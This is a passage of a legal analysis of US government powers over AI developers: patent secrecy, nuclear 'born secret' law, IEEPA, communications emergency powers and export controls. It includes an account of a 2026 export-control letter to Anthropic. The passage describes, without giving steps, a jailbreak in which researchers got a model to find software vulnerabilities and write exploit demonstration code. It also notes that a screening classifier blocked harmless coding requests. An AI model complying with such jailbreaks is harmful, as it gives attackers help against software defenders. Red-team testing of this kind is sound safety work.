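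Frontier developers have good reason to keep such a method in-house, because a patent would reveal it to every competitor and the company could hardly detect a competitor using it inside a private data center. Still, IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) reports 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025. Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims, which produced the count, said that some companies file only a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets.

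The Act is even less useful for controlling model weights. A patent applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, but does not have to submit the weights.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act makes information secret because of its subject. Congress passed the first version in 1946 and the present one in 1954. The Act defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so a physicist who works out a weapon design at home, with no government help, has created restricted data. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

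Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, found only one case in which a court directly addressed born secrets. In that case, the government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from publishing "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The article's author, the activist Howard Morland, had pieced the bomb's design together from public sources and interviews.

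In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Judge Robert Warren found that Morland's article met this test. Unlike in the Pentagon Papers case, the government also had a statute that allowed it to seek an injunction. Warren reasoned that a nuclear war would also end free speech, and he barred publication in March 1979.

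The ban lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, another Madison publication, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that described the design. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional, and Warren's decision does not bind other courts.

The case is evidence that a judge may stop a private publisher from printing facts gathered from public sources, at least when the subject is the hydrogen bomb. But the injunction became useless as soon as someone else published the same facts. An AI method that several laboratories had discovered independently would be just as hard to keep secret.

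The Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI output. If a chatbot correctly described a secret nuclear weapon design, the description would arguably be restricted data as soon as the model generated it. A developer might therefore have to stop its models from producing such designs, but the Act gives officials no general authority over its training methods.

### Why officials can't simply classify AI research

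Officials classify most other secrets under Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in 2009. It lets them classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. They must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear link to national security. The Invention Secrecy Act is unusual because, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, it also covers private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls.

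Some of a frontier developer's work can meet the order's conditions for classification. The Pentagon could classify the details of how it uses Claude Gov, or research it pays Anthropic to do, and Anthropic's cleared employees would have to protect that information. The Pentagon couldn't classify a training method that Anthropic developed with its own money for its commercial models. Investors have claimed that Biden officials spoke of classifying the mathematics behind AI, but the order gave officials no authority to classify private research.

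A president could rewrite the order to remove the ownership condition. That would change what officials may classify, but it would not bind a private company without a new statute. The Espionage Act, which prosecutors use for most leaks, probably would not fill the gap, because courts have generally read it to protect information that the government itself closely holds.

### What Congress would have to change

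To classify AI research at its source, Congress would have to define the secret information by subject, as it did for nuclear weapons, so that the law covered even research that the government did not own and for which no one had applied for a patent. The law would also need to name an agency to decide what to classify and what to release, set penalties, authorize injunctions, and create a system of security clearances so that developers' own staff could lawfully discuss their work.

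Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent for such a law. They compare advanced chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science, and argue that the major questions doctrine would require Congress to act. Their comparison is weakest on what should count as secret, because instructions for building a bomb have few other uses, while the same training algorithm can produce a translation tool or a model that helps people design pathogens. A definition broad enough to include the dangerous advances would probably also cover much of what universities teach.

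Requiring security clearances would probably give the government more control over frontier developers than banning publication would. The developers already hide many of their best methods from one another, so they would lose little by not publishing them. But officials could deny clearances to foreign researchers, on whom American laboratories rely heavily, and so keep them from working on the most advanced models.

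### The constitutional objections

Mark and Scher work for organizations concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and favor limits on dangerous models, but they call classifying AI research a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it takes place. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no demonstration of AI's destructive potential comparable to the evidence about nuclear weapons. The government might now have stronger evidence about a particular method, but that would not justify secrecy for a whole field.

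They also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and teach, but not weights, which nobody can read and which work as instructions to a machine. If they are right, the Constitution gives the most protection to the material a research secrecy law would target. Their view of weights is open to challenge, since some researchers publish weights so that others can study the model. They note that courts might give a company's commercial research less protection than academic work.

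Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for releasing models to be easier to defend than research secrecy. The system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

The Invention Secrecy Act has never faced a full First Amendment test. The Federation of American Scientists calls secrecy orders on private inventors "constitutionally suspect", and the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no First Amendment challenge to one at the time. Damnjanovic brought such a challenge the next year, but it settled. The government could more easily defend a secrecy order than a law that made AI research secret as soon as it was written down, because a patent applicant has asked the government for a benefit and could have kept the invention private, while the AI researcher would have asked for nothing.

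Enforcement would also be difficult. Mark and Scher explain that a trial over leaked secrets can force the government to reveal more of them, so agencies often prefer administrative penalties. An agency can take away an official's clearance or a contractor's work, but it has much less leverage over a university researcher who has neither.

A company could also object under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. If a developer could use its algorithm but not license or sell it, the algorithm would lose part of its value to the developer. Congress could provide compensation, as it did in the Invention Secrecy Act, but if the algorithm saved billions of dollars in computing, a fair payment could be very large.

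## Can emergency economic powers be used against an American AI developer?

Emergency economic powers can be used against an American AI developer, but mainly by cutting off its dealings with foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American economic sanctions, lets the president block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest. It does not let him order an American company to train, change or hand over a model when no foreigner is involved. Biden's 2023 order relied on both the Defense Production Act and IEEPA, but used IEEPA only to learn about foreign customers of American cloud companies. A separate law on wartime communications goes further in one respect by letting the government close or take over communications facilities.

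### How IEEPA works

To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. A new threat requires a new declaration, according to the statute as published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

These conditions rarely stop a president. An emergency lasts a year, but the president can renew it indefinitely. Congress can end it by joint resolution, which the president can veto. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling on President Trump's tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

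After declaring an emergency, the president may investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit transactions, but only those involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest". The Treasury interprets "property" to include money, goods, contracts, services and patents, and it counts indirect interests. The president can also demand records and, according to the text on OpenJurist, a legal website, require anyone to report under oath on a transaction that IEEPA covers, before or after it happens.

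The penalties are much heavier than those of the Defense Production Act. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the government can impose it without proving intent. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A developer that sold $50 million of model access to a blocked customer could owe $100 million, while the maximum fine for refusing to answer a survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act is $10,000.

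IEEPA also has exemptions. The most important one for AI is the Berman amendment of 1988, which Congress widened in 1994. It stops the president from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any medium, whether commercial or not. The listed examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds. The amendment does not protect material that is subject to certain export controls, or disclosures that break the espionage laws. Another exemption covers personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

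### Foreign customers in the 2023 order

Biden relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad, rather than declaring a new one for AI. Trump had already used that emergency on 19 January 2021 to order identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies. Officials worried that hackers could rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones.

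Three subsections of Biden's order, reprinted in House Document 118-75 with his letter to Congress, added AI to this program. Section 4.2(c) told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. Section 4.2(e) let the secretary use all of the president's IEEPA powers to carry out the other two subsections.

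The order's use of the two laws matches their limits. Biden used the Defense Production Act for American developers, whose training runs might involve no foreign party, and IEEPA only where a foreign customer or reseller was part of the transaction.

Until the secretary set technical conditions, section 4.2(c) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster large enough to be reportable. Section 4.2(b), which governed American developers, treated these as separate triggers for reporting. An American developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations on a smaller cluster would therefore have had to report the model, while a foreign customer could have done the same without appearing in any report.

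### The cloud rule that never took effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* on 29 January 2024, three days after it sent its survey to AI developers. The proposed rule would have required American cloud companies to collect every customer's name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it.

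Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign training runs they knew about. The draft defined knowledge to include awareness that a run was highly probable, so a company could not have avoided the duty by choosing not to confirm it. The commerce secretary could have barred or restricted accounts from a foreign country, or those of particular foreigners, after finding that the country or those foreigners were involved in malicious cyber activity. This would have let officials stop some training runs, which the reporting mandate for American developers did not.

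The draft left unclear which models developers would have to report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition might cover every sufficiently large model, because the secretary would set the technical limits later. The covered abilities ranged from finding software flaws to generating disinformation, which almost any capable chatbot can do.

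The rule would have affected most frontier developers only indirectly. It would have covered services that let customers run their own choice of software, so selling answers from a finished model would probably not have counted. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have had to comply as cloud companies. An American developer renting their machines would have had to give identifying details, but its training runs would not have been reportable.

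Critics doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, shared the government's aim but considered the proposed measures ineffective. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* describes warnings that honest AI developers would move to foreign cloud companies. Some commenters wanted the Commerce Department to abandon the disclosure requirements.

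BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump canceled Biden's order in January 2025, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted. The cancellation removed the instruction to report foreign training runs, but Trump's own 2021 order, which called for the basic identity checks, remains in effect.

Without a cloud rule, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* attributes the growth of data centers there partly to this gap. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close it under export-control law rather than IEEPA. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and may require a license for shipments of advanced chips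 to overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies.

IEEPA might have been a safer basis for that rule. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the customer received no chip, software or technology, and it had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. Under IEEPA the government would not have to call the rental an export, because the law covers transactions in which a foreign national has an interest, and renting computers to a Chinese company is plainly one.

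### What an IEEPA order could do to a developer

A president could bar an American developer from selling model access to a named country, company or person, and sanctions already do this for places such as Iran. He could also stop the developer from paying a foreign supplier or renting a foreign-owned data center. Trump has recently spoken of restricting American companies' data centers abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, though it is unclear what he intends. IEEPA could support such a restriction if the president tied it to a foreign threat.

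IEEPA also reaches foreign investment, since a foreign fund's shares in a developer are property in which a foreigner has an interest. The government's limits on American investment in Chinese technology began under the same law. An order could even bar a developer from employing nationals of a particular country, because an engineer's employment contract gives the engineer an interest in property. OFAC's sanctions usually treat people living in the United States as Americans for this purpose, but that is a regulatory choice a president could depart from.

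A broad order could cost a developer with customers around the world much of its revenue. The government might then offer to lift the order in return for concessions that IEEPA does not authorize, such as changes to the model. The legal limit on direct orders would not prevent such bargaining, though a court might block an order if the company could prove that the foreign threat was a pretext.

The most worrying precedent for an American company is the Global Relief Foundation case. The Treasury froze the Illinois charity's assets in December 2001 while it investigated suspected links to terrorism. The charity argued that IEEPA did not apply because an American corporation owned the money. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed. It looked at who benefited from the property rather than who held legal title, and the charity held the money for the benefit of people abroad.

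An AI developer with foreign shareholders is in a different position, because it uses its assets for its own business. If the government treated every company with a foreign shareholder as foreign property, IEEPA would cover most large American corporations. A court would probably reject that reading. But the Treasury can freeze assets before it has to defend the freeze in court, and the developer could not pay its staff or electricity bill in the meantime.

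In June 2025, Trump narrowed one route to such an order by limiting the cyber emergency's sanctions to foreign persons. The Treasury had previously been able to block "any person" involved in certain attacks. The White House said the change would prevent the sanctions from being misused against domestic political opponents. A later president could reverse the change.

IEEPA does not allow a permanent takeover of an American developer. Its only power to confiscate property applies during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only to property of foreigners who took part in or aided the attack. IEEPA does not cover a training run on American-owned machines, for American customers and with no foreign party. It also gives the government little basis for stopping a developer from publishing its weights publicly, because the developer sells nothing and can claim the exemption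 for informational materials. Export controls, which rest on a different statute, are the more obvious tool.

### The TikTok and WeChat injunctions

In August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on transactions with the Chinese owners of the video app TikTok and the messaging and payment app WeChat. He used an emergency declared under IEEPA in 2019 over foreign technology in American networks. The Commerce Department then prohibited American companies from distributing the apps or hosting their traffic.

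On 19 September Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban before it took effect. She found that the ban raised serious First Amendment questions because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. In her view, the government had considerable evidence that China posed a threat, but little evidence that banning WeChat for every American user would address it.

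TikTok won on the text of IEEPA. On 27 September Judge Carl Nichols in Washington halted the ban on new downloads. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not videos, but Nichols concluded that the ban would at least indirectly regulate informational materials and personal communications, which IEEPA exempts. He also rejected the government's claim that TikTok users' posts fell under the espionage laws. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia relied on the exemption for informational materials to block other parts of the ban, in a case brought by people who made videos for the app. Nichols extended his injunction in December.

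These were preliminary rulings by trial judges. President Biden withdrew both of Trump's orders in June 2021, before any appeals court decided the IEEPA question. Congress later passed a law aimed at TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. That history suggests a president is more likely to succeed under a statute written for the purpose than under IEEPA.

An AI developer could use the same argument if the government prohibited foreign access to a chatbot, since the chatbot's answers are text sent between countries. The comparison with TikTok is imperfect because OFAC's sanctions rules do not exempt material that was not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answers on request. The exemption also excludes exports of software subject to the Commerce Department's export regulations. Published papers and weights would be easier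 to defend than a paid service, and rented computing power hardly counts as information.

### What the tariff ruling changed

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on most imports. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs. The majority found no mention of taxes or duties among the nine verbs in IEEPA's list of powers, and refused to read "regulate" as including a power to tax. It also noted that no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs.

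The ruling left the ordinary sanctions powers intact. The Court described the verbs in IEEPA as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples. A ban on serving a foreign customer fits that description, as does a reporting duty for cloud companies, which also has an express basis in the statute's provision on records. But a president could not use IEEPA to take a percentage of a developer's foreign sales, because the Court held that the statute does not let him raise revenue and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

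A president who wanted to control domestic training might invoke *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). The Court upheld the president's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, even though IEEPA's text did not authorize it, partly because Congress had long accepted presidential settlements of such claims. The 2026 majority called that case "exceedingly narrow", so the government could hardly cite Congress's failure to pass an AI law as permission to act without one.

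The justices did not settle whether the major questions doctrine limits presidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that only two other justices joined Roberts in applying the doctrine, so that part of his opinion is not binding. Justice Elena Kagan and two others found the statute's ordinary meaning sufficient. A developer fighting an order about its domestic operations would probably not need the doctrine either, because the statute's text requires a foreign interest.

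### Section 706 and control of communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency powers over radio and wire communications, even when no foreign interest is involved. The radio powers apply during a war or any national emergency that he proclaims. The wire powers, which Congress added in January 1942, require him to proclaim a war or a threat of war. He may then close "any facility or station for wire communication", or let a government department use or control it. The government must pay just compensation.

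No president is known to have used section 706 against an internet service. The nearest historical example came under a different law. During the First World War, Congress authorized President Woodrow Wilson to take over the telephone and telegraph companies, and the government ran them for a year from August 1918.

Online AI models mostly reach their users through cables, so the wire powers matter more. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental" to transmission. A government lawyer could argue that the servers answering a chatbot's users fit that definition. The developer could answer that its servers compute, and that a telephone company or internet provider does the transmitting. The government's reading would also make any office with a computer and an internet connection a wire facility. The tariff ruling suggests that the Supreme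 Court would be reluctant to find such a broad power in an old emergency law.

The government would have a better case for closing or controlling the network links to a data center. That could stop a developer from selling access to its models, but it might also cut off the data center's other customers. The developer could challenge it as a restriction on speech, and could still train new models there and let staff in the building use them.

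## Can export controls stop a developer from releasing a model?

Export controls stopped a release in June 2026, although the law behind them concerns foreigners. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. It obeyed within hours, although Commerce's legal case was weak in several places. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made promises about future models.

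### How export law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs the export of most commercial technology, and BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Unlike IEEPA, the Act needs no declared emergency, and unlike most of the Defense Production Act, it does not expire.

BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology that could help a foreign military or otherwise threaten American security. Each entry has a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the code, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Companies can send most unlisted commercial products abroad without a license, but BIS can still require one if it distrusts the buyer or the use. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review license applications.

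Export controls can apply to technology shared within the United States. If a company there releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under this rule, a chip designer in California who shows controlled drawings to an Iranian colleague on a work visa has exported them to Iran. The rule does not cover releases to US permanent residents.

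The regulations exempt technology and software that the owner has published, meaning made available for anyone to obtain and pass on. A developer that posts its model's weights for anyone to download can therefore argue that export controls no longer apply to those weights.

BIS usually changes its rules by publishing them, but it can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which requires a license for particular transactions as soon as it arrives. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company that willfully ignores a letter risks criminal prosecution, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a company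 fighting a letter in court mostly has to argue that BIS exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

### The control on weights that nobody enforced

BIS first added model weights to its export control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI diffusion rule was mainly about which countries could buy advanced chips, but it also created code 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the 2023 reporting mandate. The rule exempted models with published weights, as well as closed models less advanced than the best open ones, since a foreign buyer could already download something as good.

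Under this rule, a developer would have needed a license to copy covered weights to a data center in most countries, though companies based in close allies got an exception. A related provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology. But the rule would not have stopped the developer from selling customers abroad access to the model, because the weights would have stayed on its American servers.

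It would probably have affected foreign employees less than the 2026 letter did. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule because of worries about the effect on American business.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) recounts. It formally rescinded the rule, and removed the control on model weights (code 4E091), only in its November 2026 rule on chips for overseas data centers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although Rozenshtein and others describe the diffusion rule as rescinded in May 2025. The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce acted against Anthropic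 in June 2026. Enforcing it would have achieved little, because foreign customers never received Anthropic's weights.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure.

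Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license for any export or transfer of either model, including access by foreign nationals inside the United States and by Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give specific details of the government's concern.

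The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was an "is informed" letter. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

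The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also supplied its computers, had found one in Fable 5. Its researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their findings, reportedly through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

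Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so other laboratories could check the claim.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a much more serious account. He said the jailbreak enabled "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its public statements, and called the order a misunderstanding. A third explanation, reported from a single source, was that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this.

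Some of the disagreement was about what should justify a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches. A government can control a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do, or simply because it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defense works only under the first approach. Hoefer thinks the second deserves more respect than its critics give it, because a government can't take back an ability that has already spread. But the second approach could cover nearly every frontier model, and Commerce had published no standard showing which approach it was using.

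### Why Americans lost access

Under Lutnick's order, Anthropic could in principle have kept both models open to US citizens and permanent residents, but it would have had to know who they were. An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but not their citizenship. If the order had covered only people abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses and kept most of its American users. But the order also covered foreigners in the United States, so a French student in Boston needed a license even if her American roommate did not.

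Business customers made the problem worse because many connect their own software to Claude. When a bank employee queries Claude through an internal tool, Anthropic may see only the bank's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that could call the two models and check whether foreign employees could use the models, even indirectly.

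Anthropic could have cut everyone off and then readmitted people who proved their status. But it said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and checking 200 million of them at a million a day would have taken 200 days. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it made the order much more visible. That is possible, but the order took effect immediately and carried severe penalties, so a company with no political motive would probably have done the same.

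Anthropic's other models stayed online. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them and angered Europeans.

Because of the rule on foreign employees, a letter about an unreleased model could disrupt its development. Frontier developers employ many researchers from abroad, and Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could exclude some of the people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Such letters are confidential, so the public might never hear of one unless the company announced it.

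BIS cannot use export controls to stop a company from training a model with American staff or selling it to customers it has verified as American. The controls are least useful against a developer that publishes its weights, because the developer can claim the exemption for published material. If its letter arrived before the upload, BIS might answer that uploading weights to a site open to foreigners is itself an export. That argument is untested and would raise First Amendment objections.

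### Is using a model an export?

Commerce's legal case depended on whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using rented computing power or hosted software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

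Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines what counts as "release" of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely potential access to it. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering a program from its machine-readable form. The regulations do not treat sharing that form with a foreign national as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer might recover the source code from it. The comparison probably understates how practical distillation is. Distillation is a reason to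 limit bulk use by suspicious accounts, but it can't easily justify blocking a Canadian who wants help with a spreadsheet.

Rozenshtein considered a narrower theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so if a model writes instructions for a controlled hacking tool, that answer might be technology. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which was the point in dispute.

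Commerce's reliance on the military-intelligence rule was also strained, because that rule concerns particular countries and Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national. The government's best defense is that a spy can open an account from anywhere, so a license requirement limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. Mondaq accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worry, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide license requirement on that basis.

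The law is clearer about model weights. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat weights as technology and access to them as a release of that technology. BIS could therefore have barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from accessing the weights with much less legal risk than it took by cutting off foreign customers.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which ended most of what Legion had asked the court to stop.

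### What Anthropic gave in return

Lutnick loosened the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, and he exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

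On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

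Anthropic had also worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked the technique Amazon had found in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

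Some of this was not new. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it has its own reasons to fix jailbreaks. But the commitment on future models went well beyond the flaw that had caused the dispute. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No statute requires a developer to get the government's approval before it releases a model. The license requirement let officials withhold the product until they were satisfied, which the 2023 mandate never did.

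Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion in May, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress. That is about $129 million a day. If the two models had brought in a tenth of it, an 18-day shutdown would have cost Anthropic about $230 million, minus revenue from customers who would have switched to Claude models that were still available.

### What Congress asked

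Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. One was Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had challenged Raimondo over the 2023 mandate. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked twelve questions, including what evidence supported the military-intelligence finding and whether other models had the same abilities. They also asked whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, whether any other developer had received such a letter, and whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies.

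At a House hearing in July, Kessler said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because BIS does not necessarily use the same process for "is informed" letters as for licenses (S&P Global, 2026). That may fairly describe BIS practice, but it also means that Commerce took a widely used product off the market with fewer formal checks than it would apply to an ordinary license application.

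Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary testing framework Trump ordered on 2 June. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer gave developers little reason to regard the framework as purely voluntary.

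### Emil Michael's warning

In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic before the February 2026 ultimatum, broadened the threat. He had just become a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, responsible for the government's relations with AI companies. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that he would use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate.

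In the interview, as reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Michael was asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He said they were and pointed to earlier limits on exporting encryption. He said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and had come under export controls within two hours. He added that people could count on the administration to "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". His account of the refusal matches Sacks's, but both men spoke for the government's side.

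Michael's words matter because officials are supposed to base licensing decisions under the 2018 Act on how an export would affect national security or foreign policy, not on cooperation. A developer that received a letter after refusing a contract term or criticizing the administration could cite the interview as evidence that the security reason was a pretext. A claim of retaliation had already helped Anthropic win in San Francisco.

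The Cato Institute called the statement a possible case of jawboning, in which officials use threats to get what the law does not let them demand. It objected that the government had published no reasons for the June controls and no threshold for imposing them again. It also warned that a president could use the same power against a company whose model he considered "too woke" or biased.

A company can challenge such a decision in court, contrary to Cato's claim. Legion sued within two weeks, and a developer could argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the First Amendment. But lawsuits take time, and the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's challenge to the supply-chain designation. The June controls, by comparison, deprived the company of its two newest models for 18 days and ended on the government's terms.

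## How can the government act on AI developers through their investors?

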